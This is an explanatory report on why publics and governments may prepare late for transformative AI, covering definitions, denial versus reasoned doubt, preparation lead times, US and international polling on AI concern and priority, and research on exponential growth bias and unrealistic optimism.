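# Public awareness, denial and the politics of preparing for transformative AI

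## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some economists, technology executives and politicians think it may arrive within years or a few decades, and argue that governments will prepare for it too late. One common explanation is that people have not heard what may be coming, do not believe it, or would rather not think about it, so governments feel little pressure to act.

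Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a compact version in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years. Most of the people concerned, he complained, "are unaware that this is about to happen", and he added that "people just don't believe it". These are two complaints, and they do not sit easily together. Someone who has never heard a forecast cannot disbelieve it, and someone who has heard it and thinks it is nonsense gains little from hearing it again. (A year later Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that Amodei was changing the narrative.)

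Other versions of the claim locate the problem elsewhere. In *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, former US transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg (2025) acknowledged that AI already had plenty of media attention and public interest, but he still called the country, including the Democratic Party, "dangerously underprepared". Bill Gates told Reuters that no government in the world is ready (*Governments worldwide are way behind on AI, says Bill Gates*, The Straits Times, 2026). In *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences*, Rosman (2026), writing from South Africa, accused governments themselves of underestimating how fast AI could automate cognitive work.

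Some people who follow the field don't accept the premise. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI safety, cited the order as a clear sign that society would give AI something close to the attention it deserved. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How large a change

The term goes back to a grantmaker's attempt to decide what to fund. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test with three routes, any one of which would do:

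- AI systems could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives the transition.
- They could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs worldwide in 2016, or more than half of all wages.
- A technology such as AI surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition directly.

Software that drafts an office's letters for six clerks to check is a useful tool, but it isn't transformative AI. Software would qualify as transformative if it could do the work of most of the world's offices for what the clerks cost.

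Later papers have changed the definition, so a forecast for one version doesn't apply to the others. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) credits Karnofsky with the definition but adds a condition about speed, a "much shorter time period", that the 2016 wording lacks. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) sets a stricter threshold, requiring machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help.

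Ordinary readers tend to underestimate how large a change "transformative AI" refers to. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which introduced the term, found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it. The staff suspected that this was partly due to talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. A person can therefore have heard of transformative AI and expect it soon, but be thinking only of modest improvements to software such as spreadsheets.

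### From hearing to acting

The claim describes a sequence of steps. People hear of transformative AI, believe it may come soon, think it matters, rank it high among their concerns, support a policy and accept its drawbacks, and press their government, which then acts. The sequence can fail at any step, and the remedy depends on which step fails.

| Link | What someone stuck there might say | What might plausibly help |
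|---|---|---|
| Hearing of it | "AI? You mean the chatbot?" | Plain information |
| Believing it may come soon | "They have promised this for decades." | Evidence from people the listener trusts |
| Thinking it matters | "It will be like the internet. We'll adjust." | A concrete account of what would change |
| Ranking it high | "Sure, but the rent is due." | A visible event, or a tie to worries the person already has |
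| Supporting a policy and its costs | "Do something, but not with my taxes." | A cheaper policy, or a fairer split of the bill |
| Pressing the government | "My vote won't change anything." | Organised groups, or a party that takes up the issue |
| Government action | "The bill is in committee." | Votes in the legislature, capable agencies |

"Low awareness" means that the warning hasn't reached people, which is a break at the first link in the table. "Denial" is a refusal by someone who has already received the warning, and it can happen at several of the later links.

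Health psychologists use a similar sequence, the precaution adoption process model, to describe how one person decides to guard against a risk. Its stages are unaware, aware but unengaged, deciding, decided for or against, acting, and keeping it up. *Factors associated with vaccine intention in adults living in England* applied the model to COVID-19 vaccination before a vaccine existed. It left out the "unaware" stage, assuming that every participant knew of the pandemic, and its survey still included undecided and unwilling people. *Cognitive-behavioural theories and adherence*, a paper on HIV treatment, concludes that people who do not know of a hazard face different barriers from people who know and decide against acting. *Pregnant Women's Intentions to Implement Safety Practices for Preventing Infant Injury* applies the same reasoning to how pregnant women intend to protect their babies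 from injury, and notes that the information people need varies from stage to stage.

The parallel with vaccination holds for about half of the chain. A person who decides to be vaccinated can book an appointment, but a person who decides that the country needs a new unemployment scheme has to get a government to build one. *The Quality of Democracy* (2004), a political science article, traces the remaining steps, from citizens' preferences to their votes, to the choice of policymakers and then to policy, and finds that the connections "can be subverted at each stage". The causes include control over information, incoherent party programmes and unrepresentative election results, so a well-informed and worried public can still fail to get a policy.

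Governments can also act on the advice of officials or experts without waiting for the public, and some advocates try to persuade policymakers directly. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a 2026 forum post by the head of a think tank, argues that policymakers are worrying about the wrong risks and need to be alerted to the right ones. The author admits to having a stake in that diagnosis, since the think tank's work is to alert policymakers.

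Examples from a town on a river illustrate many of the terms. *Awareness* means having heard of something, and does not imply belief or concern. A resident who knows that the council has published a flood map is aware of the risk, even if she thinks the map is wrong. *Salience* is how high an issue ranks among the things a person thinks about or votes on. If asked what the council should fix, the same resident may name rents, schools and the bus timetable before the river.

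*Preparation* means the laws, institutions, money and plans a society puts in place before a disruption. It includes a levee finished before a flood, but not sandbags laid during one. *Public buy-in* means the public accepts a policy, including its costs, enough for a government to adopt and keep it. If residents support building a levee but vote out the council over the tax that funds it, the policy lacks public buy-in.

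Officials have limited attention too. *Difficulties of eschatological policy making* describes a hypothetical senior policymaker whose morning is taken up by a land war in Europe, inflation, the United States and China, and a briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. An earnest young person with a PhD then says that something like a god will arrive in two years. Even without denying any of this, the policymaker can move on to the next meeting because the warning is less salient than the morning's other problems.

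A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. In the river town it might be a flood in the next valley. People who worry about AI often call such an event a "warning shot". *Warning shots*, another forum post, describes its author's earlier assumption that one would come and that politicians would then legislate in time.

A *survey experiment* shows different texts to randomly assigned groups of respondents and compares their answers. The council might send a random half of a sample a letter with photographs of the last flood and the other half a plain letter, then ask everyone whether they support the levee. Because the split is random, a difference in support too large to be due to chance must come from the photographs. The method can show whether a message changes opinion on the day, but it takes other evidence to show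 whether the change lasts or affects how people vote.

### Denial and reasoned doubt

In *States of Denial* (2001), Stanley Cohen, a sociologist who studied how people live with the knowledge of atrocities, distinguished three forms of denial by what the person denies. Counterparts to all three are easy to find in talk about AI and jobs.

In *literal* denial, a person rejects the fact: "Nobody is losing work to AI. The papers made it up." In *interpretive* denial, the person accepts the fact but gives it another meaning: "The firm let forty clerks go, but that was restructuring, not automation." In *implicatory* denial, a phrase Cohen called clumsy, the person accepts the fact and its usual meaning but refuses what would normally follow from them: "AI will take my job and half the office's. But what can I do about it?"

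Facts may correct literal denial, but Cohen had reason to doubt that they do much to change implicatory denial. In 1990 he began working with the Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem on allegations that interrogators were torturing Palestinian detainees. Their report had an enormous impact in the media and opened a taboo subject to public discussion, but by Cohen's account the silence returned very soon. He later wrote wryly of campaigners' "touching faith" that people would react if only they knew.

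Cohen also qualified the term in ways that matter for AI. A denial can be true and made in good faith. The forty clerks may really have lost their jobs to a restructuring, and the worried employee may really have no way to change anything. Cohen noted that, strictly speaking, calling "I didn't know" a denial assumes that the speaker did know, so plain ignorance does not qualify. The term is also harder to apply to AI because Cohen's main cases were events that had taken place, while much of what people reject about AI is a forecast that no witness can yet confirm or refute.

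A narrower definition avoids some of the trouble. *Denial* is rejecting or setting aside a well-supported warning because accepting it would be unwelcome. In the river town, a homeowner who has just spent his savings on a new kitchen throws the flood map away unopened. *Reasoned doubt* is rejecting a forecast because of the evidence, while being ready to change one's mind if the evidence changes. His neighbour reads the map, compares it with forty years of river readings, concludes that the surveyors overstated the danger, and promises to buy insurance if the water ever passes the two-metre mark. Both vote against the levee, so a poll that asked only about the levee couldn't distinguish denial from reasoned doubt.

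The neighbour has counterparts among AI researchers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, wrote Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with forecasters who expect much more radical change. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone builds and deploys AI as capable and adaptable as top humans within the next decade. They have also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems improve themselves recursively. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* makes a similar point about experts in general, who disagree about dates but "are clearly not stubbornly ignoring the evidence". Some writers accuse the public of AI denial, which is risky because the motives of a whole population are harder to judge.

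### The timing condition

"Too late" needs a standard. *Lead time* is the time between a usable warning and the arrival of the disruption: if forecasters announce on Monday that the river will flood on Thursday, the town has three days. Call the lead time *L*. Let *D* be the delay between the warning and a government's decision, and *B* the time it takes to build what the government has decided on. Preparation is ready when

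*D* + *B* ≤ *L*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has six years' warning of a disruption and needs four years to build a working system of support for people who lose their jobs. It can wait two years before it starts building. If the government takes three years to decide, the system opens in year seven, a year after the disruption. Most voters would still have thought the government was acting early, because it decided three years before the disruption.

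A small error in *L* can greatly change the permissible delay. If the disruption comes after five years instead of six, that delay falls from two years to one. With three years of warning, even an immediate decision is too late, and only faster building helps. Cutting *B* also helps in the original six-year case. If officials draft the law and train staff while politicians argue, and so reduce the building time to three years, a three-year delay still meets the deadline. Public opinion mainly affects *D*, which also includes delays unrelated to the public. If *B* is longer than *L*, public awareness cannot shorten *D* enough to meet the deadline.

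Nobody knows *L* for transformative AI. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave at Anthropic, argues in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt but AI may give only a few years, so "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". In Forethought's account, Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, is at the slow end, with a median date of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. When to start counting is also debatable. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 percent or more, which some would call a usable warning but a finance minister might dismiss.

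When the time to prepare runs out depends on what "arrival" means. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and from when it starts to have measurable effects on work or security. Rules for testing dangerous systems have to be ready by the first of these dates. Income support can wait until the last, though according to the review, the gaps between these dates may not be as long as they were for earlier technologies.

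The inequality also bears on a current dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against the view, which it attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor, that society should not prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. Waiting for a risk to become immediate leaves enough time for measures that take months to build, but not for those that take years. But the inequality assumes that the disruption is coming and that the government knows what to build. A country that moves early on a wrong forecast can spend four years on the wrong thing.

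### What governments would have to prepare

"Needed policy" could mean at least four things: safety testing of powerful systems before release, support for workers whom AI displaces, emergency plans for accidents or attacks, and limits on development itself. These have different costs and opponents. An emergency plan may need little more than funding and some exercises, while a limit on development would face opposition from some of the world's richest companies.

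Agreement on the need to prepare does not extend to this list. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed *We Must Act Now*. The statement is four sentences long (ABC News, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*, 2026) and calls for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" without specifying any. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that it is not a policy platform. That may help explain why its signatories include both the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic and Daron Acemoglu, who has long been sceptical of claims about AI and productivity.

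More specific proposals differ. Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue from model use to redistribute. Rosman wants South Africa to stress-test its economic policies and build its own capacity to evaluate AI. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider argument over how to prepare as polarized. Still, the sceptics and forecasters who wrote for Asterisk agreed on a list of transparency rules, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside government. They also agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and their list includes no limit on how capable AI may become.

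## What polls show about awareness, belief and priority

Pollsters have asked Americans about most of the steps between hearing of AI and pressing a government to act, but seldom about all of them in one survey. Their questions are usually about "AI" in general rather than a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, so even very high awareness figures may not show that people are aware of the possibility of such a change.

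### Hearing of AI

In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults from 17 to 23 February, 96 percent said they had heard or read at least a little about AI. Forty-eight percent had heard "a lot", up from 26 percent in 2022. Pew dropped a short preamble from the question in 2026, but this cannot explain the rise, because the share had already reached 47 percent in 2025 with the preamble in place.

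The 96 percent figure shows that almost all Americans know AI exists, but it doesn't measure what they have heard about it. Pew also asked respondents which technology came to mind first when they thought of AI, and 29 percent named chatbots, compared with 8 percent for robots and science fiction and 7 percent for images and videos. A woman who has watched her grandson use ChatGPT counts towards the 96 percent even if she has never come across the forecast that AI could soon do most office work. Amodei's narrower complaint, that Americans don't know what may be about to happen to their jobs, could therefore still be right.

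People in many other countries have heard less about AI than Americans have. When Pew surveyed 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34 percent of people had heard a lot about AI, 47 percent had heard a little and 14 percent had heard nothing at all. People in countries with less awareness would need more basic information than Americans do.

### Believing it, and by when

In Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026), a survey of 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in August 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs, 10 percent expected little difference, and 14 percent were not sure.

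That is belief in a loose sense, since someone who expects clerical work to shrink slowly until the 2040s and someone who expects 20 percent unemployment by 2030 would both answer "fewer jobs". Still, people seem readier to doubt reassurance than alarm. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, a slide deck from Blue Rose Research, a firm that also tests which messages win support for Democrats, includes a survey of 2,716 people on 10 March 2026. If political or technology leaders promise that AI won't destroy jobs on a large scale, 67 percent distrust the promise and 26 percent trust it. If people "just don't believe" Amodei, they are more likely to doubt the date or the size of the losses than to doubt that jobs will be lost.

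Evidence on when people expect advanced AI to arrive is thinner and comes from an interested party. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that presses for limits on advanced AI. The institute ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025 and gave respondents brief descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. Forty-nine percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

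The institute's summary wrongly calls 49 percent a majority, but nearly half the sample still gave dates that slower forecasters such as Ege Erdil would consider early. It is hard to know how much weight to give these answers, because a respondent who had never thought about superhuman AI could read a description of it and choose a date within a minute. Some may also have pictured something modest, which is the usual misreading of "transformative AI", and a brief description in a survey is unlikely to prevent that.

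### How worried people are

Americans are worried about AI, but by Pew's main measure they are no more worried than three years ago. In June 2026, 52 percent said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Another 37 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 9 percent were more excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent.

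Over those same three years, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 33 to 48 percent. If hearing more about AI generally made people more worried, concern should have risen as well. The two trends therefore offer little support for the view that the public mainly needs to hear more, although averages can hide people moving in opposite directions, and a question about "daily life" may make respondents think of customer-service bots more readily than mass unemployment.

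People in most other countries are less concerned. In Pew's 25-country survey, a median of 34 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, and in South Korea the share was 16 percent.

Different pollsters have found similar views on the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults held from 24 to 28 September by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In that survey, 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. In Pew's February survey, reported in full in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), about two-thirds said AI was developing too fast and only 2 percent said too slowly.

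People expect AI to harm others more than themselves. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40 percent expected it to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 31 percent expected a negative effect on themselves. In another Blue Rose survey, of 6,594 people on 11 March, 79 percent worried that AI would leave young people with fewer job opportunities, and 56 percent worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI within a year.

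Polls give mixed results on whether young people are more worried about AI than older people. Adults under 30 were more likely than older adults to tell Pew that AI would harm society and them personally. But *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, found that 41 percent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 percent of those aged 65 or over. Both findings can be right, since a student may enjoy using AI and still expect it to harm her career. The samples also differ, because the institute polled volunteers from online panels.

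### Where AI ranks

Respondents can say they are worried about AI without weighing it against other concerns when a poll asks only about AI. Questions that list it alongside rent, health care and war are a stricter test of that worry, and AI ranks low on them.

For *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), The Argument, an American political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 6 percent listed AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not list AI among their top two issues.

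That leaves about 2 percent of voters who both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. By the same subtraction, roughly 4 percent put AI there without thinking extinction likely. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but they suggest that most of the few voters who prioritise AI have something other than extinction in mind. It would be too strong to say that the other voters don't care about AI, since someone who worries most about groceries and her mother's health insurance may well rank it third.

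Other pollsters have given respondents different tasks:

- Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026) made likely voters in contested congressional districts choose a single top priority for Congress.
- Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, reported on an open question from Pew: what one issue would voters most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about?
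- EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) collected October results from AP-NORC and Gallup, whose respondents could call as many issues important as they liked.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 and sample | Task | Result for AI | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | 5–14 May, 1,500 likely voters | Choose one top priority for Congress | 1% | Government corruption, 15% |
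| The Argument | 29 May–3 June, 3,008 registered voters | List two top issues | 6% | 27% think extinction from AI likely |
| Daniller and colleagues | 6–12 July, 2,779 registered voters | Name one issue in their own words | Below the 4% needed to appear in Pew's chart | Economy, 29% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | 8–12 October, 1,119 adults | Say which issues are among the most important in their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
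| Gallup, in EconoTimes | 1–19 October, registered voters | Rate how important each issue is to their vote | 30% "extremely important" (data-centre construction) | Iran, 47% |

The gap between 1 and 35 percent comes largely from how the polls asked the question. Respondents who can choose only one issue must pass over every other issue to name AI. In Navigator's poll, housing also received 1 percent and the conflict with Iran 2 percent, though Americans were clearly not indifferent to either. Five months later, 64 percent of AP-NORC's sample counted the Iran war among the most important issues in their vote. The 1 percent figure therefore understates concern about AI, while 35 percent is more than the share who would base their vote on it. AI trails far behind the leading issues in both polls.

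Small changes in the answer options also affect the results. In Pew's October survey, 84 percent of registered voters said the economy was "very important" to their vote (Hartig 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In another report, 50 percent called it "extremely important" (Khatib 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). The economy, health care and the Iran war led voters' priorities at Gallup (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

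PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) covered a much larger sample at the election, about 80,000 voters in all fifty states. PBS News reported on election night that about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues, including immigration and AI.

In the same week, however, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. A voter can object to a nearby data centre and its power lines without having any opinion on whether AI will transform the economy. The exit poll therefore shows that AI can matter to voters as a visible local issue, but it doesn't show that they now give transformative AI a higher priority.

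In early 2026 Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but found that it had gained more importance over the previous year than any other. An issue near the bottom has plenty of room to climb, so the speed of the rise is little evidence of where it will stop. In June, 74 percent of voters told the AI Policy Institute that AI would become a more important political issue. In the spring, however, only 6 percent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) put AI or data centres among voters' top three issues for November.

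Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, doubts that the current ranking predicts well how voters would react after a shock. Jain compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the US, was unpopular in advance, but polls did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison is only suggestive, because abortion, unlike AI, had divided American voters for decades.

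### What polls on policy leave out

Polls appear to show overwhelming support for government action on AI, but these results deserve more suspicion than they usually get. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC in September that protecting workers and keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important priorities for the government. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults that month, 91 percent considered AI guardrails important. Campaigners often cite such numbers as proof that the public is ahead of its politicians.

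Many people have no settled view on a question until a pollster asks it, and they then form an answer from whatever the wording brings to mind. In Blue Rose's polling, for example, 18 percent were optimistic about the "long-term impact" of AI "on society as a whole", while 44 percent were optimistic about "the future development of Artificial Intelligence". Part of the difference may come from the answer options, since 29 percent chose "not sure" on the question about society. But campaigners could use the same slide to claim that the public is hopeful or that it is gloomy.

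In the March survey on job losses, 56 percent worried that they or a relative would lose a job to AI in the next year, but only 52 percent worried that they or a relative would lose a job at all in that time. Losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job, so people with firm and consistent fears could not worry more about the narrower event. The mention of AI probably caused some of the worry.

People also tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. The AI Policy Institute's June report is useful here, although the institute favours regulation of advanced AI and titled the report accordingly. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June and put several proposals to them in more than one form. When voters had only to agree or disagree with a statement, support was highest:

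- 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch.
- 84 percent agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it.
- 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control.

In eight other questions on federal oversight, where voters chose between two approaches or supported or opposed one proposal, support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Because the proposals differed as well as the format, the gap between these results and the off-switch result doesn't isolate people's tendency to agree with survey statements. But the off-switch question didn't include how the switch would work or what it would cost, so respondents had little obvious reason to object.

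The alternative offered in the question matters even more. Voters preferred a ban on AI systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban by 66 percent to 21. The institute ran a similar test on local data centres, with identical wording for the ban. Support for the ban was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 percent when it was one with AI guardrails. The institute interpreted the 63 percent more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for a ban.

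Still, it is fairly clear that more people support oversight than oppose it, although the exact percentage depends heavily on who wrote the question. Even the institute's weakest result for oversight, on national-security testing of the most capable models, was 59 percent in favour and 23 percent against. The sample came from volunteers on opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than randomly recruited panels such as AP-NORC's, but sampling error alone would not erase a 36-point lead.

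The larger gap is the lack of evidence on whether people would support measures that burden them personally. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development, but few respondents would expect slower development to burden them. Blue Rose asked how the government should fund a programme for workers who lose their jobs to AI, but did not offer a tax on respondents themselves as an option. A tax on the companies that profit most from AI drew 49 percent, a tax on fortunes above $50 million drew 27 percent, and 25 percent were unsure.

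Poll questions can also leave out how much a policy would cost. Voters told The Argument that they would support a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, if AI caused the widespread problems that people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, pointed out that their support depends on whether they imagine $15,000 each or $50,000. Residents of the river town who wanted the levee but not its tax would have looked like firm supporters in most of these polls.

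### The weakest link

In the United States, the largest drop is between believing AI will have serious effects and making it a political priority. Separate polls cannot prove this, because the figures for awareness (96 percent), expecting fewer jobs (71 percent) and ranking AI among the top two issues (6 percent) come from different people who answered different questions. In its survey, however, The Argument asked the same voters about both belief and priority. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely still left AI out of their top two issues, so lack of awareness does not explain their ranking.

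A voter who puts AI first has trouble finding a party to support on the issue. In AP-NORC's September poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent preferred the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. No more than a third said the same about any of the eleven other policy areas in the survey. In February, 67 percent told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024.

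That distrust could be a reason for ranking AI low, since voters may see little point in basing their vote on a problem that nobody in office seems able to solve. Others may have more urgent bills to pay, or may tell a pollster that something is "likely" without ever having taken it seriously. Some may prefer not to think about it. All of these voters would leave AI out of their top two issues, though only the last group comes close to denial.

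## Psychological studies of how people set warnings aside

Polls can't show why a voter who thinks AI may end humanity still leaves it out of her top two issues. Psychologists and sociologists have studied for half a century why people who receive a warning do little about it. Most of their evidence comes from epidemics, climate change, storms and personal finance. There is a fair amount of research on how workers see the risk AI poses to their own jobs, but very little on how people see its other risks.

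### Misjudging growth

A person can accept every fact in a warning and still get the arithmetic wrong. When a quantity grows exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period, most people project it as if it grew by roughly the same amount each time. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias.

In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people series such as a yearly pollution index of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to predict its value five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to guess less than a tenth of the correct value. A 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, describes the error with a formula. If a series multiplies by *e*ᵇ at each step, people continue it as if it multiplied by about *e*ᵝᵇ, where β is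 typically below 0.2. With β at 0.2, someone shown a series that doubles at every step would continue it as if it grew by about 15 percent per step.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a trend in which AI capabilities double every seven months. Suppose AI can now finish tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles on the same schedule. It reaches two hours after seven months and 64 hours after 42 months. An official who sees the first increase and assumes AI will keep gaining one hour every seven months will expect seven-hour tasks at month 42. The doubling trend passes seven hours before month 20, so the official overestimates by almost two years how long the country has before AI can do a day's work.

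All of this assumes that the doubling continues. The same paper extrapolates the trend to systems in 2030 that are about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Someone who rejects that figure may be making the mistake Wagenaar and Sagaria described, or may have good reason to think the curve will flatten, as epidemic curves eventually do.

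Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and complains that researchers cite it more and more. Newer experiments still support the bias itself. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people, who extended straight-line trends accurately but often underestimated exponential ones. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, with 122 participants, found large underestimates even during COVID-19, when people had good reason to know about exponential growth. Guesses were close to the correct values when the graph used a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, call the evidence for the bias "wide and robust".

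For politics, it matters more whether correcting people's misperceptions of exponential growth changes what they support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans, run in the second half of March 2020, while US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they formed nearly a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives understated it more than liberals did.

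In the second study, a random half of participants read a three-sentence warning that many people forget how the spread speeds up. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Half gave their estimate at once, while the others first guessed four intermediate values, three days apart. The stepwise group's final estimates were 173 percent higher. In both studies, participants who received the warning or estimated in steps also supported social distancing more. If this help had made no difference, gaps in support that large would have occurred by chance only about two times in a hundred, which is moderately strong evidence.

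*The Coronavirus Exponential* describes a less encouraging experiment by Sevi and colleagues, in which support for confinement stayed the same however they graphed the data. The form of the explanation may matter. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* compared nearly equivalent descriptions, such as "grows by 9% per day" and "doubles every 8 days", and found that doubling times reduced the bias. When participants were asked how much time a measure would gain, rather than how many cases it would prevent, the median answer was correct. An older paper, *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people also did better with a shrinking series, although only about 25 percent reached the right answer. This is a guess, but an official might therefore understand AI progress more easily from the falling cost of a fixed task than from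 a rising capability score.

Nobody appears to have tested whether this bias makes people underestimate AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* only suggests it by analogy. The nearest evidence comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 US adults from 19 to 23 March. Fifty-one percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38 percent about as fast, and 8 percent more slowly. People who had expected linear progress would say "faster", but so might people who had no particular expectation before the survey.

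### Other people's jobs

People also tend to think that bad things are more likely to happen to others than to themselves. Weinstein (1980), in *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, asked 258 college students to compare their chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, the students rated their chances of misfortunes such as divorce or an early heart attack as below average, which can't be true of the whole class. In a second study, students became less optimistic after reading classmates' reasons for expecting good outcomes, though the bias did not disappear. The bias seems to come at least partly from forgetting that other people have advantages too.

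Kulesza, Doliński and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing People to Others Not Following Recommendations Reduces Unrealistic Optimism*, describe forty years of findings on unrealistic optimism, the tendency to judge one's own risk as lower than that of one's peers, as robust. When Izydorczak, Antoniuk and colleagues (2022) asked 120 people over twelve months about their own and their peers' risk of catching COVID-19, this optimism predominated for almost the entire period. Harris and Hahn (2011), in *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events: A Cautionary Note*, argued that some of the effect is statistical. If only 5 percent of a group will suffer some misfortune, most members do have a below-average risk, so answers that look like a collective delusion may partly reflect that fact.

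The same caution applies to polls on AI and jobs. Quinnipiac University found that 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30 percent of employed people were concerned it might make their own job obsolete. Fortune (2026) reported a similar gap in a Fox News poll of registered voters. About six in ten thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created over five years, while about seven in ten employed respondents had little or no concern about losing their job.

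These answers are consistent. Suppose ten clerks know that AI will replace two of them, but not which two. Each can reasonably say "probably not me", and eight will be right. Even under Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, most workers would still have jobs. To find bias, researchers have to ask each clerk how her risk compares with the other nine's.

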